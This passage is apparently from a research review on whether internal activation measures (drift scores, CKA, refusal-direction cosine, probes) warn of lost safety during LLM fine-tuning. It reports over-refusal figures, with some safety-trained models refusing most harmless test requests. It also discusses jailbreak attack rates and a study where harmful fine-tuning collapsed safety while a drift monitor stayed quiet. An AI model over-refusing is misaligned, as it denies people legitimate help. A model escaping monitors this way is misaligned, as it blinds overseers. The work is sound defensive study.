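If a prompt's activation moves by 3 along one of these directions and by 4 along another, its drift is 5. Drift measures how far the activations moved, but not which way. Suppose harmful prompts lie at +2 along one direction and harmless prompts at −2. If fine-tuning moves them to +5 and −5, the drift is 3 and the groups are further apart. If it moves them to −1 and +1, the drift is still 3, but the groups are closer together and have swapped sides.

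Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relationships between prompts instead of the position of each one. For each version of the model, the evaluator subtracts the average activation and makes a table K with a row and a column for every prompt. Each entry is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two prompts' activations, which is large when they point the same way. CKA is the cosine between the old and new tables:

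CKA = sum of (K_old × K_new) / √(sum of K_old² × sum of K_new²)

Each sum runs over all entries. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. It stays at 1 if every activation shifts by the same amount, or if the whole set rotates or stretches evenly. This prevents some false alarms but can also cause CKA to miss important changes. In the example above, CKA is 1 in both cases because prompts of the same kind still resemble each other after the groups swap sides.

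Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned each guard with a safeguard called Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization (FW-SSR). It penalizes moving activations along the 32 directions, with a larger penalty for directions along which the activations are large. The overall penalty is strengthened when it and the ordinary training loss pull the weights in opposite directions. The method protects a model during fine-tuning and does not repair one that has already failed, although the researchers describe the results as recovery.

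The table compares the original guards with the two fine-tuned versions. The gap is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, and the Fisher score divides this gap by the spread within the two groups. The refusal figures come from a separate test that used only 20 harmful prompts and sorted answers by keyword.

| Guard model | Refusals out of 20 | Drift | CKA | Fisher score | Gap |
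|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, original | 17 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 12.19 |
| Granite Guardian, fine-tuned | 0 | 48.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Granite Guardian, with safeguard | 15 | 30.44 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 11.36 |
| LlamaGuard, original | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 12.34 |
| LlamaGuard, fine-tuned | 3 | 45.99 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 9.97 |
| LlamaGuard, with safeguard | 5 | 38.00 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 11.25 |
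| WildGuard, original | 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 11.03 |
| WildGuard, fine-tuned | 1 | 17.21 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 7.94 |
| WildGuard, with safeguard | 4 | 17.17 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 8.64 |

The WildGuard results are a good reason not to rely on the drift score. With the safeguard, drift barely changed, from 17.21 to 17.17, but refusals rose from one to four and ASR fell from 17.1% to 3.6%. A developer who monitored only drift would have thought the two versions equally damaged. However, Hossain and colleagues explain the low ASR by citing a gap of 62.7, while the table gives 8.64, so the ASR and drift figures may come from different runs or layers.

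Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety better than drift does. The Granite Guardian results fit this conclusion well. With the safeguard, its activations still moved a long way, but CKA stayed at 0.98 and the model refused 15 of the 20 prompts. The WildGuard and LlamaGuard results fit it badly. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly while its ASR nearly doubled. CKA fell to 0.83 in both models, but WildGuard refused fewer prompts and LlamaGuard refused more. The ASR figures also suggest that the protected WildGuard became safer than the original, but CKA cannot show such an improvement because the original always scores 1, the maximum.

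Granite Guardian's collapse may not be a loss of safety in particular. After fine-tuning, all 20 of its answers were ambiguous and three of the internal measures were zero. This suggests that its final activations were nearly the same for every prompt. If so, the model could no longer tell any requests apart, harmful or not. A numerical fault could also produce these results. A monitor would have caught this failure, but so would reading a few answers.

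It is also unclear how well the safeguard preserved Granite Guardian's internal structure. The gaps in the table imply that it kept 93% of the original separation. In a plot of the model's final layer, Hossain and colleagues give distances of 20.39 for the original model, 0.04 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.80 with the safeguard, which would mean that it kept only 14%. They do not explain the difference. The safeguard also trains on the prompts they used to measure drift, so lower drift on those prompts is partly what the training aimed for.

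The behavioural tests also have weaknesses. They use 20 prompts, so each answer changes the refusal rate by five percentage points. Keyword matching is poorly suited to guard models, which usually output a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the original LlamaGuard gave ambiguous answers to 18 of the 20 prompts. No test measures over-refusal, so the protected WildGuard's low ASR could be partly due to it rejecting too much.

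Hossain and colleagues recommend CKA and the Fisher score as early warnings, but they measured the guards only before and after fine-tuning. They would have needed to measure several checkpoints in between to learn whether either score changes before behaviour does.

### How soon drift scores react

In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) tested how soon different scores react to gradual damage. The main score, Shesha, originally measured whether a single model's activations are consistent with each other. Raju randomly splits the activation dimensions into two halves and, for each half, makes a table of the distances between all pairs of prompts. Shesha is the rank correlation between the two tables, averaged over 30 random splits. It is close to 1 if prompts that are near each other in one half are also near each other in the other.

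For the drift experiments, Raju used the same name for a different calculation, which compares the tables before and after a change:

drift = 1 − rank correlation of (distances before, distances after)

This difference undermines Raju's explanation of the results. Raju says Shesha is sensitive because rotating the activations can change it, whereas CKA stays the same. That is true of the split-half version, but rotating the whole space doesn't change the drift version, because the cosine distances in the tables stay the same. A likelier explanation is that a rank correlation gives every pair of prompts similar weight, while the largest entries in the table dominate CKA.

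Raju compared 23 pairs of models, nearly all of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Shesha drift averaged 25.1%, about twice the 12.9% from 1 − CKA. For Llama models, Shesha drift was more than five times the 1 − CKA value. The two measures have different scales, so Shesha's larger values do not establish Raju's conclusion that it is more sensitive.

The early-warning test used 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers. Raju added increasing random noise and recorded the level at which each score passed 5%. Shesha passed 5% before CKA in 19 models (73%) and at the same level in the other seven. On average, Shesha passed it at a noise level of 0.123 and CKA at 0.136. Accuracy fell by only 0.4% at a noise level of 0.10 and by 1.4% at 0.15, so both scores usually passed 5% before accuracy fell much. Shesha's small lead is partly an effect of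 scale, because a score that produces higher numbers reaches 5% sooner. "Before" here means at a lower noise level, not at an earlier step of training.

Procrustes distance reacted sooner than either, at an average noise level of 0.040. To compute it, an evaluator rotates one set of activations to match another as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Small differences across many dimensions add up, so this distance can grow even when the model works as well as before.

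Raju therefore counted false alarms, meaning alarms when accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. In the paper's text, Procrustes raised false alarms in 44% of stable cases and Shesha in 7.3%. A chart in the paper gives 38.7% and 6.5%, and Raju does not explain the difference. Both sets of rates would fit 48 false alarms for Procrustes and 8 for Shesha, out of 109 stable cases in the text and 124 in the chart, so Raju may have changed which cases counted as stable. Procrustes's rate was about six times Shesha's in both sets. In the text, CKA had the same 7.3% rate as Shesha, so Shesha had no advantage over CKA on this measure.

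Much of the gap between Shesha and Procrustes comes from using the same 5% threshold for both. When Raju instead set the thresholds to allow false alarms in 5% of stable cases, Shesha caught 90.2% of the damaged models and Procrustes 85.4%. Raju also computed the AUROC, which summarises performance over all thresholds, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. It was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA.

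In these tests, Raju measured damage as a loss of accuracy in judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and did not test whether models refused harmful requests. All the scores predicted the loss of accuracy about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. This is unsurprising because adding noise increased every drift score and reduced accuracy, so any score that rises steadily with noise would do well. Fine-tuning might weaken refusals without causing such general damage, and then we could not use these correlations to judge how well the scores would detect the change.

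Another of Raju's experiments suggests that a general drift score may not be enough. The split-half score hardly predicted how easily an experimenter could change a model's sentiment judgments by editing its activations (correlation 0.10). A version that used the sentiment labels predicted this very well (correlation 0.96). A safety monitor might likewise need labels for harmful and harmless prompts, though Raju did not test one.

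### Monitoring answers instead of checkpoints

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested safety directly in *When Do Model Internals Help?* They trained three chat models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to prefer the safe one. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless examples. The average ASR on AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak, rose from 2.7% to 43.6%.

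The average hides large differences between the models. ASR rose from 6.7% to 86.9% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.3% to 41.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 0% to 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 65.3% to 66.6%. A model can therefore lose much of its safety while its task accuracy barely changes, so Raju's results do not show that a drift score would warn of such a loss.

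Guan and colleagues also compared probes with text monitors, which are separate language models that read the conversation. They trained four kinds of probe on Qwen2.5-32B's activations, using 20,000 answers with safety labels. They fine-tuned one text monitor, based on Qwen2.5-7B, on the same answers and used another, Qwen3Guard, without further training. The test answers came from Qwen2.5-32B under AIM and another jailbreak. Among the probes, the rolling probe performed best overall. It scores each token, averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and keeps the highest average.

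| Monitor | AUROC on complete answers | Harmful answers caught | Median position of first alarm | False alarms on safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% of the answer | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

The last three columns show results for monitoring while the model is still writing. Qwen3Guard caught slightly more harmful answers and caught them sooner, but the rolling probe had fewer false alarms. Qwen3Guard also needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation, because the probe reuses activations that the model has already computed.

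False-alarm rates were hard to set in advance. For complete answers, Guan and colleagues chose thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe answers. On new answers, the false-alarm rate was 5.6% for Qwen3Guard, 12.2% for the rolling probe, and 19.0% for a probe that averages over all tokens. The researchers had only 51 safe answers for choosing the thresholds, too few to set a low rate precisely.

In the final experiment, a refusal replaced the answer whenever the rolling probe raised an alarm. For the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, this cut the average ASR over the two jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%, slightly below the 5.8% measured before the harmless fine-tuning. Over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The monitor therefore made the model much safer with little loss of usefulness, at least against attackers who do not adapt to it.

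Guan and colleagues ran the finished answers through Qwen2.5-32B and applied the probe to that model's activations, so this result provides little evidence about the damaged model's activations. The extra pass also removes the probe's compute advantage. Text monitors can work about as well. On a smaller DPO model, blocking with Qwen3Guard reduced ASR under AIM from 18.5% to 2.2%, the same as with the probe. Under the other jailbreak, Qwen3Guard did slightly better, with an ASR of 1.6% compared with 3.5% for the probe.

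Monitoring single answers lets a developer block harmful answers from a model that has already become unsafe, whereas monitoring checkpoints should warn the developer that a model is becoming unsafe. Blocking did not change the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, so anyone who could run the model without the probe would still get its harmful answers. An alarm 14% of the way through an answer gives no advance warning during training, and Guan and colleagues note that it may not even come before the harmful part of the answer.

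A developer could give every checkpoint the same harmful requests and count the probe's alarms. But the checkpoints would have to write answers, so this would be a behavioural test scored by a probe that takes little compute. The probe's accuracy might also change between checkpoints, so a fall in alarms could mean that the model had become safer or that the probe had stopped working. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, the probe that averages over all tokens caught 98.6% of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-32B but only 24.1% of those from Qwen2.5-1.5B, with thresholds meant to give the same false-alarm rate.

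### Lead time, false alarms and the right harm

A useful warning has to come early enough to act on. Its lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the point at which the harm passes a preset level. To measure lead time, evaluators have to find that point by testing behaviour at closely spaced checkpoints. Lan and colleagues, for example, ran fresh attacks at too few checkpoints to show whether the best carrier moved before the model became vulnerable.

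In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did measure lead time, but for a different harm, called emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on a narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Before fine-tuning, they found seven directions in the model's activations for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. They then used a small statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. A prediction above 6% raised an alarm.

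On 468 checkpoints from runs on three new datasets, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms at 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor that instead used the total size of the change in activations missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints. The original monitor detected dangerous checkpoints very well but gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the checkpoint where the harm passed 6% in four runs, at that checkpoint in 16, and after it in four, so the median lead time was zero.

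An internal measurement that gives no early warning can still be useful if it takes fewer resources than testing the model's answers. But frequent behavioural tests can work well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes an experiment with checkpoints every five training steps, each tested for misaligned answers. On average, the models had learned 93% of their intended task before misalignment appeared, so developers could have stopped training in time without measuring activations. An internal monitor should give an earlier warning than such tests, or a similar warning with fewer resources.

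The false-alarm rate a developer can accept depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are. Nearly half the checkpoints in the test by Nghiem and colleagues were dangerous. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous and the monitor had the same error rates, it would catch about 98 of the 100 dangerous checkpoints among 10,000 and raise 198 false alarms. Two in three alarms would then be false. This may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a short behavioural test, but not if it leads to a full adaptive attack.

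To estimate false alarms fairly, researchers need training runs that change a model a lot without making it dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues made such runs by pairing each dangerous answer about extreme sports with a harmless answer to the same prompt and training separate models on each set. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the harmless answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones. But no model trained on harmless answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the models trained on dangerous ones. The monitor still had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, because it used the pattern of change across the seven directions as well as its size. Lan and colleagues also observed larger drift in a less robust run, but without a comparison like this, such drift could reflect just a larger change in the model.

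A false-alarm rate also applies only to the kind of model and training that researchers tested. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to Qwen2.5-14B without refitting it, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Fitting it to that model's own training runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. Even refitting did not make the monitor reliable for models that started out misaligned. Developers therefore need examples of safe and dangerous runs from their own setting, and collecting them reduces the savings from monitoring.

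Finally, researchers have to validate a warning against the harm it is supposed to predict. Nghiem and colleagues left refusals out of their misalignment score and did not attack the models, so their results do not show that the monitor can warn of a rising ASR. To test this, evaluators would have to run fresh attacks at checkpoints before and after an alarm. They would also have to attack some checkpoints where the monitor gave no alarm, to find any failures it missed.

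## Replay training and the refusal direction that did not predict safety

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that drift in the refusal direction did not predict harmful compliance. They fine-tuned models on three harmless tasks in a row, using four training methods that differed mainly in how they used a small set of safety examples. The method that best preserved the refusal direction in Mistral-7B left the model complying with 46.7% of harmful requests. Another method turned the direction by about 44 degrees and cut harmful compliance to 1.0%, although the model also refused many harmless requests.

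### Two ways to use the same safety examples

A model that learns one task after another tends to lose earlier skills, and it can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Replay counters this by mixing examples of the earlier behaviour into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 training examples. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looks harmful with a helpful answer.

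One way to use such an example is to train on the supplied safe answer, which makes its words more probable. The other is to match the original model's logits, the scores a language model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Both models process the same safe answer, and training penalises the new model wherever its scores differ from the original's. The technique comes from *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), which saved the scores during training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado took them from the original model before any fine-tuning.

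Training minimises the sum

loss = task loss + β × safe-answer loss + α × score-matching loss

The safe-answer loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the supplied answer. The score-matching loss is the average squared difference between the new and original scores. If the original model gives two tokens scores of 4 and 1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 3 and 3, the loss over those two tokens is (1² + 2²) / 2, or 2.5. Setting each coefficient to 0 or 1 gives four conditions:

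| | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | Task training only | Score matching |
| β = 1 | Safe answers | Both |

The researchers ran the four conditions on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The models were trained on three tasks, which were code generation, summarising German-language text and answering science questions. These tasks can be arranged in six orders. The researchers ran task training alone and the combined method in all six orders, and the other two conditions in three. They repeated all four conditions in one order with two more random seeds. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are averages over the three orders that all conditions share.

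The researchers measured attack success rate (ASR) on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright. They measured over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest and on 500 from OR-Bench-hard, a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful. They computed the refusal direction from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts, always at the same layer and token position in each model, and tested ablating it on 60 other harmful prompts.

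The task-only runs had 936 training updates per task, compared with 1,032 for the other runs. Rerunning them with the same number of updates and the same batching as the others changed average ASR by at most 3.3 percentage points, far too little to explain the main results.

### Task order and the loss of safety

Without safety examples, ASR ended above its original level in every order on both models, though the size of the increase depended heavily on the order. Mistral started at 52.1% and ended between 57.9% and 76.2%, while Llama started at 5.8% and ended between 19.6% and 52.1%. On both models, the two orders that finished with science questions had the highest final ASR.

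The same task can do very different amounts of damage depending on what the model was trained on before it. Llama's ASR rose only to 10.4% when it learned science questions first, but ended at 47.7% on average when it learned them last. A developer who tested that task alone would have greatly underestimated the risk. Later training can also reverse some of the damage. In one Mistral run, ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final code task.

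Other studies found different effects of task order. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in all six orders. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9, and changing the random seed affected the score more than changing the order. But the score averages refusal with truthfulness and social bias, so it could hide differences in refusal. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), reordering four tasks raised one baseline's final ASR from 7.8% to 15.5% but lowered another's from 15.5% to 12.8%.

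The effect of task order in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs is probably not due to chance. Across three seeds of one order, the standard deviation of ASR was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, much less than the differences between orders. On Mistral, average ASR with a second seed was again highest when science questions came last and lowest when code came last. But the gap shrank from about 13 points to 8, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

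### Similar directions, opposite behaviour

The table shows Mistral's internal measurements alongside its behaviour. Length is the length of the refusal direction, and cosine compares that direction with the original model's.

| Mistral-7B | Cosine | Length | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 2.89 | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Task training only | 0.737 | 2.08 | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
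| Safe answers | 0.718 | 2.44 | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Score matching | 0.976 | 2.92 | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Both | 0.960 | 2.85 | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |

Training only on the task and training on safe answers rotated the refusal direction by almost the same amount, but the resulting models' attack success rates differ by 68.6 points. Score matching and the combined method both left the direction nearly unchanged, yet their attack success rates differ by 39.6 points. An alarm that triggered when the cosine fell below 0.9 would have flagged both the safest and the least safe of the four models. Monitoring the direction's length would not have helped either, because the model with the longest direction complied with nearly half of the harmful requests.

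The two-by-two design makes it fairly clear that the cosine did not predict ASR because the two responded mostly to different parts of the loss. The cosine stayed high whenever the model trained to match scores, while training on safe answers made ASR low with or without score matching.

Drift in the refusal direction was an even worse guide to safety in Llama. Training on safe answers turned the direction the most, to a cosine of 0.827, but gave the lowest ASR, 1.2%. Task training alone turned it less, to 0.891, and gave an ASR of 38.3%. Treating more drift as a sign of less safety would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order.

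A large rotation of the refusal direction is still a good reason to test the model's answers. When the models trained only on harmless tasks, the direction rotated and safety fell. The link that Cao and colleagues found between internal separation and harmful compliance also came only from harmless fine-tuning. Once the training data include safety examples, the direction can rotate because the model is learning to refuse more or because it is forgetting how to refuse.

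### The cost in harmless requests

The ASR of 1.0% is much less impressive given the rise in over-refusal. After training on safe answers, Mistral refused 66.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard, up from 13.0%, and its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 4.8% to 28.0%. The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, but it became much more cautious about both. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports a more extreme outcome from training on two datasets with refusals as answers. Both brought ASR to zero, but neither produced a model that refused selectively.

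The ordinary task scores did not reflect this drawback. Mistral's final score on code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) notes that tests of this kind consist of requests that look harmful and do not represent what users usually ask, so 66.4% is not the share of everyday requests that the model would refuse.

Developers can reduce over-refusal by making more of the safety examples harmless. In two orders of the combined method on Mistral, the researchers raised the harmless share from 30% to 50%. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 to 15 points, while ASR rose by 1 to 6 points. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a larger reduction from adding one harmless prompt for every harmful one. An 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks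 fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while its ASR on one set of jailbreaks rose by 3 to 5 points.

Adding score matching to safe answers also reduced over-refusal, though it made Mistral somewhat less safe. The combination worked better on Llama, where XSTest over-refusal fell from 24.9% to 10.5% and ASR hardly changed, at 1.4% against 1.2%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also calculated how much each signal changes the effect of the other. On Mistral, safe answers cut ASR by 68.6 points without score matching and by 39.6 points with it, a difference of 29.0 points. Much of this difference arises because score matching alone had already cut ASR to 46.7%, leaving fewer than 68.6 points for safe answers to remove.

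### Why keeping the original direction kept the original faults

Before fine-tuning on the new tasks, the Mistral model already complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* describes it as a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanisms". Score matching kept the fine-tuned model close to the original, so it prevented most of the damage from the new tasks but left most of the original harmful compliance in place.

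This is because the score-matching loss is zero at the start of training, when the new model is identical to the original. It grows only when task training moves the model away from the original, and it then pulls the model back. The safe-answer loss is above zero even at the start, because the original model never gives the supplied wording a probability of exactly 1, so it can make the model more cautious than the original.

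The researchers kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered. Every example therefore had good behaviour to preserve, but preserving those refusals through score matching did not make the model refuse requests that the original model would have answered. Training on safe answers for the same examples did carry over to new requests.

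Llama, by contrast, complied with few harmful requests but refused too many harmless ones. It refused 72.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard, and 74.9% after score matching.

The same technique can work very well when the original model is safer. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and used that model's scores as the target. After further training on mathematics problems, ASR was 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5% with score matching. A cosine near 1 is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the model behaved safely at the reference checkpoint, and evaluators should report that behaviour with the cosine.

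### Refusals that survived ablation

The drift results leave open whether the refusal direction still controlled refusal after training. To test this, the researchers removed each final model's own direction, not the original one, and calculated

relative drop = 1 − (refusal rate after ablation) / (refusal rate before ablation)

On Llama, the result depended on the training method. After score matching, ablation removed 71% of refusals, close to the 69% it removed in the original model. After training on safe answers, it removed only 6%. Both models had refused nearly all of the 60 harmful prompts before ablation, so afterward the score-matched model still refused about 28% of them and the model trained on safe answers about 94%. The difference held across three seeds of one order.

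After training on safe answers, Llama's refusals barely depended on the direction that the researchers had measured, so a monitor that tracked this direction would have measured something largely unrelated to refusal. Refusal may have spread over several dimensions, or the direction may have moved. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which the direction appears, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado looked at only one layer and position per model. They accept that their result does not prove that refusal became multidimensional.

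Their estimate of the direction may also have been weak from the start. In the original models, ablation removed 42% of refusals for Mistral and 69% for Llama. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reported a much larger effect in four unmodified models. Ablation cut their refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%, and removing a random direction changed nothing. The smaller effect in Mistral and Llama may be due to the choice of prompts. The harmful prompts came from OR-Bench and the harmless ones from XSTest, so the measured direction may partly reflect differences between the two collections. A broader set of prompts might give a better direction. Joad and colleagues built one from all eleven of their kinds of refusal, and removing it suppressed every kind.

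The researchers also did not test whether the altered model still answered harmless prompts, so its remaining refusals do not prove that it has a useful backup mechanism.

The relative drop is easy to misread when a model refuses few prompts to begin with. After task training only, Mistral refused about 15% of the 60 prompts, or nine of them, and the average relative drop was −0.29, which means only two or three more refusals. In a model that refused 59 of the 60 prompts, the same number of extra refusals would change the relative drop by only about 0.04. Across three seeds of one order, the average was −0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so even the sign is uncertain.

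The measure also exaggerates a difference between two other Mistral models. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by about 22 points after score matching and 19 points after training on safe answers, or 13 and 11 prompts out of 60. The relative drops, 0.32 and 0.19, make the direction look much more important in the first model because that model refused 70% of the prompts before ablation, while the second refused 99%. Reporting the refusal rates before and after ablation would avoid both problems.

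### Direct requests and stronger attackers

A third model, Gemma-2-9B, gave similar results in the one order where the researchers compared all four conditions. Training on safe answers lowered ASR from 2.1% to 1.2% and raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard from 79.0% to 91.6%, while score matching left ASR at 2.1%. Ablation again removed fewer refusals after training on safe answers, 15% compared with 59%. All three models are small by current standards, and automated judges scored every answer without a human check.

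The larger limitation, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado acknowledge, is that they sent only direct harmful requests and ran no adaptive attacks. Their results show that the refusal direction does not correctly rank models by how often they comply with such requests, so a high cosine cannot guarantee robustness. An attacker can always send the plain request, so Mistral's ASR under the best available attack must be at least the 46.7% they measured after score matching.

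The worst-case ASR is unknown for the models with a low direct ASR. The direct ASR of 1.0% after training on safe answers could rise a great deal under attack, and the models might then rank differently. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety*, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data complied with none of the plain requests but had an ASR of 31% under the GCG attack.

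Guo and colleagues attacked models after sequential fine-tuning, using a GCG search on 100 harmful requests that ran for 20 steps instead of the usual 500. Their eight training methods ranked in nearly the same order under attack as on the ordinary safety tests, which gives some reason to expect that tests with direct requests help predict how models respond to weak attacks. But the model whose training data included 10% safety examples, the closest of the eight to training on safe answers, refused only 49.3% of the attacked requests, and a full-length search would probably have succeeded more often.

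## Training a model against the quantity being monitored

Fine-tuning often weakens refusal and rotates the refusal direction in the same run. Several research groups have therefore added a penalty on internal drift to the training loss, and others train models to lower the score that a probe gives their answers. Both approaches have made models much safer in some tests. They also change what an evaluator can infer from the internal measurement, because a model trained to keep drift low will probably show low drift whether or not it is safe.

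### Penalties that hold refusal in place

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction turned in all three chat models they fine-tuned, and turned fastest early in training. They suspected that this drift was one cause of the loss of safety, and they designed a penalty called ProCon to test the idea. Before training, they record how far the activation x at each answer token extends along the original refusal direction r̂. They then penalise any change:

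loss = task loss + α × sum of |x_new · r̂ − x_old · r̂|

The sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the training answers. If r̂ = (1, 0), moving an activation from (3, 2) to (5, 2) adds 2α to the loss, while moving it from (3, 2) to (3, 9) adds nothing.

The training data were 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. The researchers tested the models on two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), which they measured with a list of refusal phrases.

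| Fine-tuning | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| The same, with 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The light penalty barely helped Llama 3. A penalty about ten times as strong reduced task accuracy when applied throughout training, so Du and colleagues used it only in an early phase. When they also added the safety examples, reasoning accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning.

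The penalty clearly helped lower ASR on Llama 2, where the safety examples alone left it at 35.3%. Its contribution on Llama 3 is less certain, because SWAT, a method that directs early training towards parts of the model that matter less for safety, reached 11.0% with the same examples and no penalty on the refusal direction.

The averages also hide a weakness to the AutoDAN jailbreak. A GPT-4o judge graded answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. With the early penalty and no safety examples, Llama 3 scored 1.13 on one set of plain requests, close to the original model's 1.11. Under AutoDAN it scored 3.96, compared with 1.00 for the original. Someone who tested only the plain requests would have thought the penalty had restored the model's safety.

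*RefusalGuard* applies a similar idea to a whole subspace. The method leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small edits to its activations. It penalises the part of each edit that lies inside a refusal subspace, which the researchers estimate from the original model:

loss = task loss + λ × average squared length of the edit inside the subspace

If the subspace is the horizontal axis, an edit of (3, 4) has a penalty of 9 and an edit of (0, 4) has none.

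After ordinary LoRA training on ten harmful examples, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate (ASR) of 69% to 75% on three sets of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, ASR was 0.9% to 2.0%, but accuracy on school mathematics was 67%, compared with 76% for LoRA. The loss of accuracy was smaller when the training data were harmless mathematics problems: RefusalGuard scored 79.3% and LoRA 81.0%, with an ASR of 3.5% to 5.0% for RefusalGuard and 34% to 39% for LoRA.

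LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in more than the penalty, so varying λ alone is a better test. With λ at zero, ASR was 41% and drift, measured here as 1 minus the average cosine of the principal angles, was 0.31. With λ at 0.5, ASR was 7%, the same as before fine-tuning, and drift was 0.05. The penalty therefore seems to work. These ASR figures are higher than those in the main results, so the tests probably differed.

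Drift and ASR both fell at every step as λ increased. Because the researchers changed both by varying λ, this doesn't prove that drift predicts safety. A model trained in another way could have low drift and a high ASR. The safety tests also used fixed prompts, with no attacks optimised against the protected model.

### Safety can collapse while drift stays low

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) produced this combination deliberately in *Safety Anchor*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 500 harmful examples while penalising the distance between its new and original activations at every layer. Between steps 120 and 480, the average distance stayed at about 35, while the share of harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful requests rose from 12% to 59%. Harmless fine-tuning without a penalty moved the activations further.

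Penalising changes to the weights gave the same result. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance from the original weights fell from 0.90 to 0.88, while harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%.

Like the drift score Hossain and colleagues used, this distance does not measure direction. In two dimensions, training could move an activation around a circle centred on its original position without changing the distance.

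This penalty treated all directions alike, so the result doesn't refute ProCon or RefusalGuard, which restrict movement along directions linked to refusal. But those penalties can also miss changes. Suppose the average harmful activation is (3, 0) and the average harmless one is (0, 0). If fine-tuning moves only the harmful average, to (3, 3), its projection onto the original refusal direction is still 3, so ProCon's penalty is zero even though the refusal direction has turned by 45 degrees. ProCon also measures projections only on the training examples, which are mostly harmless unless the developer adds safety data.

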